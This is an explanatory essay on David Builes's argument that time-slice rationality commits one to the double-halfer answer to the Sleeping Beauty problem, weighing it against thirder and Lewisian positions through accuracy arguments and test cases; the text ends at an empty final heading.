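# David Builes on Time-Slice Rationality and the Sleeping Beauty Problem

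## What are the Sleeping Beauty problem and time-slice rationality?

Time-slice rationality is the view that what you should believe now never depends directly on what you believed earlier. In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* (2020), the philosopher David Builes argues that anyone who accepts this view is committed to a particular answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a well-known puzzle about probability and memory. They should think, at every stage of the imagined experiment, that a fair coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails.

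The claim is conditional, and Builes spends most of the paper on the link between the two ideas, so a reader who rejects the view about belief can still accept the link. Both ideas bear on self-locating belief, which is belief about one's own place in the world, such as who or where one is or what day it is. Philosophers have worked on the subject intensively since 2000, partly because, as Builes points out, it affects how we should understand objective chance, interpret quantum mechanics and assess the case for multiple universes.

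### The experiment

On Sunday, experimenters tell Beauty, a perfectly rational agent, their whole plan. They will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. However it lands, they will wake her on Monday morning and tell her that evening that it is Monday. If the coin landed Heads, they will then let her go. If it landed Tails, they will give her a drug that makes her forget all of Monday, put her back to sleep, and wake her again on Tuesday before letting her go. She cannot tell the two wakings apart. Builes asks what Beauty's credence in Heads (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) should be when she first wakes on Monday morning, and what it should be that evening, once she knows that it is Monday.

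Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention. Robert Stalnaker had named it after learning of similar examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and game theorists had already discussed a version in 1997. As Elga describes it, the experimenters use the drug after every waking. This makes little difference, and Elga notes that the drug need not exist, so long as Beauty believes the set-up is as described. Builes's second question matters more, because people who agree about what Beauty should believe in the morning can disagree about the evening.

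### Three answers

Elga defended a credence of 1/3 on waking. David Lewis replied in 2001 that it should be 1/2, and should rise when Beauty learns the day. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* (2008), Christopher Meacham argued that it should be 1/2 both on waking and after she learns the day. Builes recommends the same answer to believers in time-slice rationality.

| Position | Heads, Monday morning | Heads, Monday evening | Defender | Motivation |
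|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | Elga | Over many runs of the experiment, about a third of all wakings follow Heads. |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | Lewis | Waking gives Beauty no new evidence about the coin, but learning that it is Monday does. |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | Meacham | Credence in what the world is like should change only when the set of worlds that might be actual changes, and here it never does. |

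Beauty might be in any of three situations when she wakes: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. A thirder gives each of them 1/3. Halfers of both kinds give the Heads situation 1/2 and, assuming that Beauty has no reason to favour either day, give the two Tails situations 1/4 each. In the evening Beauty learns that it is Monday, which rules out Tails and Tuesday. Elga and Lewis then scale up the two remaining credences and keep the ratio between them. The thirder's 1/3 and 1/3 become 1/2 and 1/2, while Lewis's 1/2 and 1/4 become 2/3 and 1/3. Meacham has Beauty first divide her credence among possible worlds, then divide each world's share among the positions she might occupy in it. The 1/4 she gave to Tails and Tuesday therefore all goes to Tails and Monday, and Heads stays at 1/2.

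Meacham contrasts the views by asking what happens to your credence in a world when the number of positions you might occupy in it changes but the worlds you consider possible stay the same. On Elga's view, your credence rises and falls with that number, while on Meacham's it doesn't change. On Lewis's view, your credence stays the same when the number increases and falls when it decreases.

In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Nick Bostrom (2007), another double halfer, finds this last combination hard to justify. Lewis counts the news that it is Monday as evidence about the coin, but not the news that the experiment is now under way, although both are purely about Beauty's own position in time. Against the thirder, Bostrom imagines that Tails brings a million further wakings instead of one. By the thirder's reasoning, Beauty should then wake with a credence of 1/1,000,002 in Heads, which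 seems an extraordinary degree of confidence about a fair coin, particularly one that nobody has tossed yet. A thirder could reply that in a long series of such experiments almost every waking would be a Tails waking, so the example probably won't move anyone who already found the frequency argument convincing. According to Builes, the thirder position is still the most popular of the three.

### Centred and uncentred propositions

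Meacham's answer depends on the distinction between uncentred and centred propositions. An uncentred proposition is purely about what the world is like, for instance that space-time is curved. A centred proposition is also about who or when you are, for instance that today is Tuesday. Builes tells them apart by noting that two people who share an uncentred belief are either both right or both wrong, but if two people each think "it is Monday", one may be right and the other wrong.

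Following Lewis, Builes makes the distinction precise using centred worlds. A centred world pairs a possible world with the location in it of a particular person at a particular moment. A proposition is any set of these pairs. It is uncentred if, whenever it contains one pair, it contains every pair with the same world, and otherwise it is centred. If we ignore everything except the coin, two worlds are possible for Beauty when she wakes, and three centred worlds: Heads on Monday, Tails on Monday and Tails on Tuesday. "The coin landed Tails" is uncentred because it contains both Tails pairs, while "It is Monday" is centred because it contains only one of them.

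Many philosophers think centred beliefs are not just a form of ordinary belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) collects the examples that persuaded them. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief was "I am making a mess", and only that belief explains why he stopped and rearranged the cart. In Lewis's example, two gods know every uncentred truth about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Beauty could be in a similar position. If someone told her on waking that the coin had landed Tails, she would know how the world had gone but, as Bostrom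 observes, she still would not know whether it was Monday or Tuesday.

Centred beliefs are a problem for conditionalization, the standard rule for how credences should change. When you learn something, the rule has you set your credence to zero in every possibility that the new evidence excludes, and scale up the rest so that they again sum to 1. Anything you become certain of therefore remains certain. This is reasonable for the atomic number of lead, but not for the time. In Meacham's example, you are watching a clock that you know to be accurate. At 9:00 you are certain that it is 9:00, and strict conditionalization would require you to remain certain of it when the clock reads 9:01. The rule also cannot raise a credence from zero. On Sunday Beauty is certain that it is not Monday, so conditionalization alone could not bring her to think, on waking, that it might be.

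Philosophers broadly agree that the rule needs amending or supplementing, but they agree much less about how. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties your credence on Thursday that it rained yesterday to your credence on Wednesday that it is raining today. Another, which the encyclopedia attributes to Meacham among others, starts from uncentred propositions such as "it rains on Wednesday" and works out the centred ones afterwards. A more radical response is to deny that today's credences must be constrained by yesterday's at all.

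### Time-slice rationality

Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, a paper of 2015, defends that response for beliefs of every kind. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. For Hedden, the relation between two time-slices of the same person has no more importance for rationality than the relation between time-slices of two different people. (The word carries no metaphysical baggage here: Hedden does not assume that people are literally made up of temporal parts.) Builes takes over Hedden's definition, which combines two theses:

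- *Synchronicity*: which attitudes you ought to have at a given time does not directly depend on your attitudes at other times.
- *Impartiality*: in settling what you ought to believe, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

The first thesis includes the word "directly" because what you thought yesterday may well affect what you should think today, through the memories and other traces it left. Hedden denies only that yesterday's attitudes matter beyond their effect on your present state of mind.

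As for Impartiality, suppose you know that you will feel optimistic about your health once you open your blood test results. You should then be optimistic already. Hedden agrees, but attributes this to the better evidence you will have by then, which is the same sort of reason you should defer to a weather forecaster. You have no reason to defer to your later self if you will be in a worse position to judge than you are now, for example if you will be drunk and overconfident about driving home.

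Hedden argues that time-slice rationality can still explain why it seems irrational to change your mind without new evidence. He describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but different physicists at a conference who hold those same four views do not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists presumably have different evidence, while Frank's time-slices all have the same evidence. On the version Hedden prefers, a given body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, so at most one of Frank's four views can have been fully rational. Your credences at any moment should then equal the uniquely rational starting probabilities, conditional on all the evidence you have at that moment. As long as you never lose evidence, this produces the same changes over time as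 ordinary conditionalization. Lisa Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, has criticised attempts to replace requirements across time in this way. Builes does not rely on the assumption that evidence always supports a single set of credences.

Sarah Moss, whom Builes cites alongside Hedden as a defender of time-slice rationality, instead defines it as the claim that there are no essentially diachronic norms of rationality (a diachronic norm links attitudes at different times, and a synchronic norm concerns attitudes at one time). This is close to Synchronicity, and the word "essentially" allows diachronic norms that follow from synchronic ones. Moss's definition has no clause corresponding to Impartiality. Moss also supports the view on different grounds, arguing that analogies with ethical theories favour time-slice theories of how to act when the outcome of a decision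 depends on something indeterminate.

Hedden's main motivation comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans and vaporises her body, and at the same moment creates two perfect duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. Suppose Lefty immediately learns something new. Hedden argues that what Lefty ought to believe depends on what evidence Lefty has, and that we can work it out without settling the dispute about survival. Conditionalization gets this wrong, because it makes Lefty's credences depend on Pre's only if the two are the same person.

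A defender of conditionalization could replace identity with psychological continuity, since Lefty and Righty are both psychologically continuous with Pre. Hedden raises two objections. Continuity comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how to build those degrees into a precise rule. It is also unclear why continuity should matter to belief, since what you ought to believe depends on evidence. The second objection seems to me more serious, because someone might still find a rule that handles degrees.

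Builes calls the underlying thought the No Reference intuition, which says that the requirements of rationality should not refer to personal identity over time. It excludes only requirements that apply differently depending on who is identical to whom, so facts about identity can still be evidence. For example, if two witnesses tell you the same thing and you then discover that they were one person, you should usually give the testimony less weight. Builes treats No Reference as part of time-slice rationality and bases much of the argument on it, including the argument from accuracy that leads to credence 1/2.

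The other motivation is a modest form of internalism, the view that what you ought to believe depends on your own perspective. If that perspective consists of your present mental state, your past attitudes can matter only through their effects on that state, and Synchronicity follows. Hedden uses a case from Frank Arntzenius, in which a fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains when you arrive. You go by the mountains, and nobody tampers with your mind. On the road you are certain of your route. Once inside, you have only an apparent memory that you would have had either way, and Hedden concludes that your credence that you came by the mountains should fall to 1/2. Conditionalization would keep it at 1, since you have learned nothing that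 bears on the route. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem, because someone who is certain today that they had cereal for breakfast should not still be certain years later, when the memory has gone.

Hedden takes the puzzles about identity to establish both theses, but he uses internalism to support only Synchronicity. A reader who is persuaded by Shangri La but not by Lefty and Righty therefore has no reason yet to accept Impartiality or No Reference. The difference matters for Sleeping Beauty because Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog series *Posts on: Self Location*, holds that the answer is 1/3 if there are no genuinely diachronic norms on belief.

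## How does Builes get from time-slice rationality to the answer one half?

Builes reaches the opposite answer from Schwarz by asking which credence would bring Beauty closest to the truth. He offers three arguments for linking time-slice rationality to double halfing, but only this argument from accuracy leads directly to 1/2. Of the other two, one is only an argument against the thirder position and the other is only a reply to an objection.

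A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The usual measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the distance between the two. If Beauty's credence in Heads is h, her inaccuracy is (1 − h)² if the coin landed Heads and h² if it landed Tails. She doesn't know how the coin landed, so the best she can do is choose the h that minimizes her expected inaccuracy.

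Squaring the distance from the truth matters because minimising the plain distance would always lead you to an extreme credence, as Kierland and Monton (2003) point out in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*. Suppose you know that a coin lands Heads two times in three. To minimise the plain distance, you would do best to be certain of Heads. With the squared distance, your best credence is 2/3, the probability you started from. Statisticians call a measure proper when it gives you no incentive to adopt a credence other than the one you think correct.

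### Total or average inaccuracy?

If you hold a credence at several times, you can add up its inaccuracy at those times or take the average. The choice usually doesn't affect which credence is best. Kierland and Monton showed that it does in Sleeping Beauty, because the number of wakings depends on how the coin lands.

Take the total first. Heads brings one waking, with inaccuracy (1 − h)², and Tails brings two, with inaccuracy h² each. The coin is fair, so Beauty's expected total inaccuracy is

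½(1 − h)² + ½(2h²).

The slope of this curve is 3h − 1, so it is lowest at h = 1/3. If Beauty instead averages over the wakings in each outcome, the two Tails wakings together count for only h², and her expected average inaccuracy is

½(1 − h)² + ½h².

Here the slope is 2h − 1, so the lowest point is h = 1/2. Minimizing the total gives a lower credence in Heads because the total counts Beauty's error twice if the coin lands Tails.

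| Credence in Heads on waking | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 (lowest) | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 (lowest) |

On Monday evening Beauty knows what day it is, so only one of her time-slices in each outcome fits her evidence. The total and the average are therefore the same, ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest when h is 1/2. So minimising the total produces the thirder's two answers, and minimising the average produces the double halfer's. Neither produces Lewis's 2/3 in the evening. Kierland and Monton find that answer implausible but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it.

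They also see no conclusive reason to prefer either goal, so they conclude that Beauty may rationally give either answer in the morning. Builes agrees that accuracy alone can't settle the matter, and quotes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who had not seen an argument for either goal and found it hard to imagine one. Time-slice rationality is supposed to provide such an argument.

### Duplicating Beauty

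Builes argues against the total by adapting another of Kierland and Monton's examples. The experimenters wake Beauty on Monday, let her go, and toss the coin that night. If it lands Heads, nothing else happens. If it lands Tails, they create a perfect subjective duplicate of her, Tuesday Beauty, and wake the duplicate on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan and knows that the two wakings would feel exactly the same, so when she wakes, she can't tell whether she is the original on Monday or the duplicate on Tuesday.

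As before, Beauty could be in only one position if the coin lands Heads and in either of two if it lands Tails. The only relevant difference is that someone else has the Tuesday waking. Suppose Beauty wants to minimise her own total inaccuracy. Whichever woman she is, she wakes only once, so her total on Tails is h² rather than 2h². Her expected total is now ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest at h = 1/2.

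The same goal leads to 1/3 if the second waking would be Beauty's and to 1/2 if it would be her duplicate's. Kierland and Monton accept this and think that what Beauty should believe depends on whether the two Tails wakings belong to one person or two. Builes argues that a time-slicer can't agree, because the answer would then depend on facts about personal identity, which the No Reference intuition forbids. Beauty would also count her own attitudes on Tuesday but ignore her duplicate's, although Impartiality requires her to treat them alike. Averaging avoids the problem because it gives 1/2 in both cases.

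In *Doppelgänger Changes the Game*, which PhilArchive lists as forthcoming, Pavel Janda argues that thirders need not also say 1/3 in the duplicating version, because it is a different type of decision problem from the original. A thirder who accepts time-slice rationality could use this defence only if the two problems differ in something other than personal identity.

### Why a time-slicer should average

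Builes's positive argument for averaging is that a time-slicer should care only about the accuracy of the present time-slice. Beauty can't tell which time-slice that is, so her best estimate of its inaccuracy is the average over all the time-slices she might be. Kierland and Monton had already given this argument, but they treated it as optional, since Beauty might also care about the accuracy of all her opinions taken together. Builes holds that time-slice rationality rules out this second concern.

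Builes illustrates this with an analogy from ethics. One world contains three people with welfare levels of 10, 20 and 30, and another contains two people with 25 each. Total utilitarians prefer the first world, where welfare totals 60 rather than 50, while average utilitarians prefer the second, where it averages 25 rather than 20. Someone choosing selfishly, without knowing which inhabitant they would be, would also choose the second, because their expected welfare in each world is the average there. In the same way, Builes argues, someone who is selfish about accuracy and doesn't know which time-slice they are should average over the time-slices they might be.

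Strictly, the average should weight each candidate by your credence that you are that time-slice. To make the weights equal, Builes borrows a principle from Elga, which says that you should divide your credence equally among the positions you might occupy within a single world. The principle is popular but disputed. Brian Weatherson, for example, objects that nobody can spread credence evenly over an infinite list of duplicates without giving up a standard axiom of probability. But Builes doesn't need the principle to answer the question about the coin. If the coin landed Tails, Beauty's Monday and Tuesday time-slices have the same credence in Heads, so their average inaccuracy is h² however she divides her credence between the two days.

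The answer depends on which time-slices go into the average. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Tails brings a million wakings, and that on every day after Tuesday the experimenters immediately tell Beauty what day it is. If she averaged over all million wakings, her inaccuracy on Monday and Tuesday would barely affect the average for Tails, and she should wake on Monday with a credence of about 0.999998 in Heads. Ackermans uses this case against an averaging rule of Schwarz's. Builes avoids the problem by averaging only over the time-slices that Beauty might be, for all she knows. There are only two of these if the coin lands Tails, and the answer is still 1/2.

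### A total that ignores who is who

The Duplicating Beauty case rules out a total that counts only one's own time-slices. Beauty could instead add up the inaccuracy of every time-slice she might be, whoever it belongs to. Kierland and Monton do this for the duplicating case, adding Beauty's inaccuracy to her possible duplicate's, and get 1/3. The formula is the same as in the original case, ½(1 − h)² + ½(2h²), so this wider total gives 1/3 in both. It makes no reference to personal identity and treats Beauty's other time-slices as it treats other people's, so it seems to satisfy No Reference and Impartiality.

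In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) uses a total of this kind to derive a general Thirder Rule. You work out how likely each world is without regard to your own place in it, multiply by the number of positions you might occupy there, and then rescale the results to sum to 1. For Beauty, Heads gets ½ × 1 and Tails gets ½ × 2, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3.

Briggs also gives a reason for choosing between the total and the average that does not depend on persons. Causal decision theorists judge an option by what it would cause, and evidential decision theorists judge it by what choosing it would be evidence for. Beauty's credence at one waking doesn't cause her credence at the other, but it is decisive evidence of it, because she has the same credence at both. Briggs concludes that causal theorists should count every position equally and minimise the total, while evidential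 theorists should count every world equally and minimise the average. A time-slicer who accepts causal decision theory therefore has an argument for 1/3 that Duplicating Beauty does not undermine.

Builes could reply that Beauty shouldn't be trying to minimize the wider total. Kierland and Monton reject that goal in the duplicating case because they think people should try to make their own beliefs accurate, and shouldn't sacrifice that accuracy to improve someone else's beliefs. They allow that Beauty might have an ethical reason to do so. If she and her duplicate were each going to suffer pain in proportion to their inaccuracy, a utilitarian Beauty would decide on Sunday to wake with a credence of 1/3, to reduce the expected total of pain. But that is not a reason to think the coin probably landed Tails. A time-slicer can add that if you shouldn't trade your own accuracy for other people's,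 and your other time-slices count for you only as other people do, you shouldn't trade it for theirs either.

This is a good reply, but it relies on a premise that time-slice rationality doesn't contain. Impartiality requires you to treat your other time-slices and other people alike, which you could do by caring about the accuracy of all of them or of none. You get the average only if you add that you should care about none. Ackermans observes that when Beauty plans on Sunday how to update, it is hard to see why she should discount the accuracy of any of her future credences, and that she should then use the total. A time-slicer can answer that the question is what Beauty should think when she wakes, and that she need not follow her Sunday plans then.

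### Where the one half comes from

A second difficulty remains even if Beauty should care only about her present time-slice, and I think it is the more serious. The expected inaccuracy of that time-slice depends on how likely she thinks each of her possible positions is. Call the probability she gives to the Heads position p. Her expected inaccuracy is then

p(1 − h)² + (1 − p)h²,

which is lowest at h = p. Builes sets p at 1/2, the chance of Heads, and gets 1/2 back. A thirder gives 1/3 to each of the three positions, so that the formula becomes ⅓(1 − h)² + ⅔h², and gets 1/3 back. Likewise a Lewisian halfer on Monday evening would start from 2/3 and finish there. This is just what we should expect of a proper measure of inaccuracy, and it means that a thirder can accept everything Builes says about caring only for the present time-slice without changing their answer.

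Elga's principle doesn't help, because it concerns only how to divide credence within a world, and the dispute is about how to divide it between Heads and Tails. The ethical analogy doesn't help either, because it is about which of two worlds you should hope to be in, and Beauty wants to know which one she is probably in.

The obvious reply is that Beauty knows the coin is fair, so the two outcomes should have equal weight. Both of Kierland and Monton's formulas use that weighting, including the one that leads to 1/3, and Builes aims to choose between their two goals rather than defend the weights. This is a fair reply to someone who is a thirder only because they want to minimise total inaccuracy. But the frequency argument for 1/3 doesn't involve total inaccuracy. Someone persuaded by it thinks Beauty's situation on waking gives her a reason to depart from the chance of 1/2.

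People should sometimes depart from known chances. Briggs gives the example of a trustworthy oracle who tells you that a particular carbon-14 atom will decay within three months. You should then be confident that it will, although the chance is tiny. Briggs therefore replaces the chances in both formulas with the credences you would have on your uncentred evidence alone, as if from a "view from nowhere". For Beauty, these credences are still 1/2 and 1/2. But using them as the weights for her present time-slice assumes that her centred evidence is irrelevant to how the coin landed, which thirders deny.

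Builes might answer that time-slice rationality itself favours the view from nowhere. In the paper's closing remarks, he says that time-slicers and double halfers share a deflationary attitude to the word "I", which both treat as unimportant in finding out what the world is like. They do share this attitude, but that doesn't mean one view entails the other. As the Thirder Rule shows, someone can ignore which time-slices are their own and still think that the number of positions they might occupy is relevant to the coin. Builes also can't easily rely on chance alone, because he says in reply to another objection that matching credences to chances is not the time-slicer's main motivation. The accuracy argument gives time-slicers a reason not to minimise their own total inaccuracy, but they need some other reason for starting from 1/2.

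### The Halfer Rule

What Builes recommends for Beauty is one application of a general rule. Let E be your total evidence, and let E* be the strongest uncentred proposition that follows from it. Cr* is your rational prior credence function, meaning the credences you should have before taking any evidence into account, and Cr is the one you should have now. For any uncentred proposition X, Builes states the rule as follows:

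*Halfer Rule*: Cr(X) = Cr*(X | E*).

You condition your prior credences only on the part of your evidence that is purely about what the world is like. Briggs proved that minimising expected average inaccuracy always leads to this rule if the weights come from the view from nowhere. Builes notes that the rule is equivalent to the procedures that Meacham and Joseph Halpern had defended on other grounds.

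On Monday morning, the uncentred part of Beauty's new evidence is roughly that she wakes at some point during the experiment. In the evening it also includes the fact that someone tells her on Monday what day it is. Both things happen however the coin lands, so neither affects the probability of Heads, and her credence in Heads is 1/2 at both times. The rule doesn't determine how confident she should be that it is Monday, because that is a centred proposition. She needs a further principle for that, such as Elga's.

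The Halfer Rule implies what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, which says that you should change your credence in an uncentred proposition only when you learn something uncentred. Builes makes this idea central to the published abstract, where he says that time-slicers should regard essentially indexical information as never relevant to non-indexical matters. The thesis applies to far more than coin tosses, and critics have produced cases in which the rule seems to give badly wrong answers.

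### Builes's later papers

Builes has since written several papers on self-location, and two of them are hard to reconcile with the thesis. In *Look at the time!* (2022), Builes argues that we can get evidence about which times exist simply by looking at the time. Presentists believe that only present things exist. Growing block theorists believe that past and present things exist but future things don't, and eternalists believe that all three exist. Builes extends a familiar objection to the growing block theory: if past people are just as real as we are, how could we know that we are not in the past ourselves?

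Which of these theories is true appears to be an uncentred matter, while what we learn by looking at a clock appears to be centred. If what we learn from the clock is evidence for one of the theories, the Relevance-Limiting Thesis is false. The thesis may still be defensible, because on the growing block theory what exists changes as time passes. A claim about how far reality extends might then be true at one time and false at another, and so be more like "it is Monday" than like "space-time is curved".

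The conflict is plainer in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?* (2023), which Builes wrote with Caspar Hare. They start from three views that together imply that every person has a great many conscious beings in their immediate vicinity, and that the number varies widely from person to person. They then consider an argument that your confidence in these views should depend on how massive you are. According to this argument, irreducibly centred observations can be powerful evidence for or against metaphysical theories, which contradicts the 2020 thesis. But in the abstract Builes and Hare promise only to "present and assess" the argument, so neither is committed to its conclusion.

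The third paper, *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), fits better. In it, Builes defends a more precise version of the principle that you should divide your credence equally among the positions you might occupy within a world. How you apply the principle should depend on your metaphysical beliefs, in particular on whether you think that other times and other possible worlds exist concretely. Beliefs about the world therefore affect beliefs about your own place in it, and the Halfer Rule restricts only influence in the other direction. However, the paper makes the equal division that Builes assumed in 2020 less straightforward.

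None of this refutes the conditional claim that time-slicers should be double halfers. If that claim is true and centred observations can be evidence about metaphysics, then time-slice rationality is false. Builes could accept that result, but he would have to give up a view he defends at the end of the 2020 paper.

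## What does the Halfer Rule say about other cases, and do its answers hold up?

Builes's second argument is that thirders' reasoning leads to bad conclusions outside the Sleeping Beauty experiment, which Builes illustrates with three examples from other philosophers. In each example, there is only one position you could occupy in the world if one hypothesis is true, and several if its rival is true, just as Beauty wakes once if the coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails.

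Leitgeb (2010), in *Sleeping Beauty and Eternal Recurrence*, imagines that astrophysicists have narrowed the history of the universe down to two models. Either it expands forever, or it expands and contracts without end, so that history repeats. A chance event just after the Big Bang determined which, with probability 1/2 each. The obvious credence in eternal recurrence is 1/2, but Leitgeb argues that thirders must be certain of it, because they give a world more weight the more positions you might occupy in it, and a recurring universe offers infinitely many. Even if recurrence had only one chance in a million but would bring a billion cycles, a thirder's credence in it would be about 0.999.

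In Meacham's example, which Builes calls Many Brains, thirder reasoning leads to scepticism. Suppose you give some credence, however small, to the hypothesis that someone is constantly building brains in vats whose experiences are indistinguishable from yours. As more brains are built, there are more positions you might occupy if the hypothesis is true. A thirder should soon be certain that the brains exist, and also certain of being one, because the brains vastly outnumber ordinary people with those experiences.

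In Darren Bradley's Quantum Measurement case, you measure a particle and will see either Up or Down. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe divides and you have two successors, one for each result. According to a rival theory, only one result occurs, by chance, and you have one successor. You start with a credence of 1/2 in each theory. After the measurement, a thirder should think many worlds twice as likely as its rival, and each further measurement increases that ratio. Bradley objects that the ancients could then have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds by thinking of the theory and watching the weather.

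Thirders can't easily dismiss these examples, because the frequency argument for 1/3 applies to them too. If a great many universes existed, half with one history and half with endless repetition, almost every observer would live in a universe that repeats.

### One history or nine

A finite version of Leitgeb's example shows how the three positions differ. Suppose the universe has either one cycle or nine identical cycles, with equal chances. You don't know which cycle you are in, and then you learn that it is the first.

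| Position | Credence in a single history, at first | After learning that this is the first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The thirder gives each of the ten possible positions 1/10. On learning that this is the first cycle, the thirder has two positions left and gives each 1/2. The Lewisian halfer starts with 1/2 for the single history and 1/18 for each of the nine cycles. On learning the same thing, the halfer raises the single history from 1/2 to 9/10 and the first of the nine cycles from 1/18 to 1/10. With a million cycles instead of nine, Lewisian halfers who learned that they were in the first would be practically certain that history would never repeat.

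Only the double halfer treats the number of cycles as irrelevant throughout, which seems the most sensible view here. A thirder could still accept 1/10, because most people in this situation would be in a universe with nine cycles. Certainty in the infinite case is much harder to accept, because even excellent astronomical evidence for a single history could not reduce a credence of 1 if that evidence had any chance of being misleading.

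Builes allows thirders one principled way to avoid this problem, which is to minimise only their own total inaccuracy. In all three examples the extra positions belong to other people (assuming that neither successor in the quantum case is strictly identical to you), so this goal gives 1/2, as it does in Duplicating Beauty. But a time-slicer can't adopt this goal, for the reason given in the discussion of that case.

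Builes mentions two other thirder responses. Alastair Wilson argues that thirders should count positions only when a chance process decides between the hypotheses, and no chance process decided whether the many-worlds interpretation is correct. His restriction doesn't help with Leitgeb's example, which includes such a process. Michael Titelbaum's version of the thirder view avoids Bradley's conclusion if two people already share your body before the universe divides, because the measurement then doesn't increase the number of observers. Builes objects that this response also relies on a particular theory of personal identity.

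### Absentmindedness and duplicates

Pavel Janda's reply uses a distinction from game theory. Game theorists draw a game as a tree whose branching points are the moments at which a player acts. They group the points that a player can't tell apart and call each group an information set. By definition, an information set contains only one player's points. A player has imperfect recall if they forget something they once knew or did. Absentmindedness is a special case in which a player can pass through the same information set twice in one play of the game.

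In the original experiment, Beauty is absentminded because, if the coin lands Tails, she states her credence on Monday and then wakes on Tuesday in the same information set. The duplicating case has two players, neither of whom knows on waking whether she is the original or the duplicate. Janda draws a separate tree for each way of assigning these roles. Each player's information set then includes a Monday waking in one tree and a Tuesday waking in the other, but she never passes through both in a single play, so she has imperfect recall without being absentminded.

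This affects the probabilities because Elga's principle of equal division applies only to positions within a single world. In Janda's model a player never has two indistinguishable wakings in one world, so the principle doesn't apply to her. A thirder could give 1/3 to Heads, 1/3 to being the original after Tails, and divide the last 1/3 among the possible duplicates. Adding duplicates would make each share smaller but leave the credence in Heads at 1/3. Janda offers this as only one of many permissible assignments, but if it is permissible, a thirder doesn't have to approach certainty in Tails as duplicates are added.

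It is hard to see how a time-slicer could use this reply. Whether Beauty is absentminded depends on whether the player who wakes on Tuesday also woke on Monday. If a duplicate takes over the Tuesday waking, the game changes type, even though everything Beauty could notice or remember on waking stays the same. Janda agrees that the change of person produces the other differences, but considers those differences relevant to belief in their own right. If a time-slicer instead counted every time-slice as a separate player, the original experiment would also have a different player at each waking, and nobody would be absentminded in either case.

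Janda's reply is therefore useful mainly to thirders who already reject time-slice rationality, and Builes grants them that option. A time-slicer who wants to stay a thirder has to accept the conclusions about cosmology and brains in vats, or find another relevant difference. This would be a strong reason to prefer the Halfer Rule, which conditions only on the uncentred part of your evidence, if the rule had no comparable problems.

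### When the wakings look different

The rule gives Beauty 1/2 only if her two wakings are exactly alike. In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, Titelbaum (2008) describes a version called Technicolor Beauty, in which Beauty's friend on the experimental team rolls a die. If the result is odd, the friend leaves red paper where Beauty will see it on Monday and blue paper for Tuesday. If it is even, the colours are swapped. The roll is independent of the coin toss, and Beauty knows the whole arrangement.

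When Beauty wakes and sees red paper, the uncentred part of her evidence becomes that she is awake on the red-paper day. If the coin landed Tails, this was certain to happen, because she wakes on both days. If it landed Heads, the probability was only 1/2, because she wakes only on Monday. Heads gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and Tails gets 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. Blue paper would have led to the same result. So before she opens her eyes, the rule sets her credence in Heads at 1/2, even though she knows it will fall to 1/3 whichever colour she sees.

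Minimising average inaccuracy also gives a credence of 1/3. At most one waking in each world has red paper, so the average inaccuracy equals the total.

Titelbaum argues that Beauty should already have a credence of 1/3 before she looks, since either colour would lead her to it, and that at this moment she is in the same position as in the original experiment. The argument assumes a version of conditionalization that defenders of the Halfer Rule can reject, as Titelbaum acknowledges. But they still have to explain why seeing a coloured piece of paper should change her credence in Heads. Under their rule, even listening for a fly would change it. If a fly has a one in ten chance of appearing at each waking, independently, the rule reduces her credence in Heads to 10/29, or about 0.34, when she hears one, and to 10/21, or about 0.48, when she doesn't. The more such details she notices, the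 closer she gets to 1/3. Real wakings are full of them, so anyone who followed the Halfer Rule in real life would end up very close to the thirder's answer.

The same reasoning undermines one of Builes's three examples, Quantum Measurement, which has the structure of Technicolor Beauty. You have one successor on the chance theory, who sees Up or Down at random, and two on many worlds, one who sees Up and one who sees Down. If you see Up, the uncentred part of your evidence is that someone in your situation sees Up. That has probability 1 if many worlds is true and 1/2 if the chance theory is. The Halfer Rule therefore raises your credence in many worlds from 1/2 to 2/3, and it would do the same if you saw Down. A thirder reaches 2/3 as soon as the universe divides, and a double halfer reaches it on seeing the result. Bradley's complaint about the ancients applies to both views. Eternal Recurrence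 and Many Brains still favour the Halfer Rule, because the observers in them have exactly the same experiences.

### Today's coin

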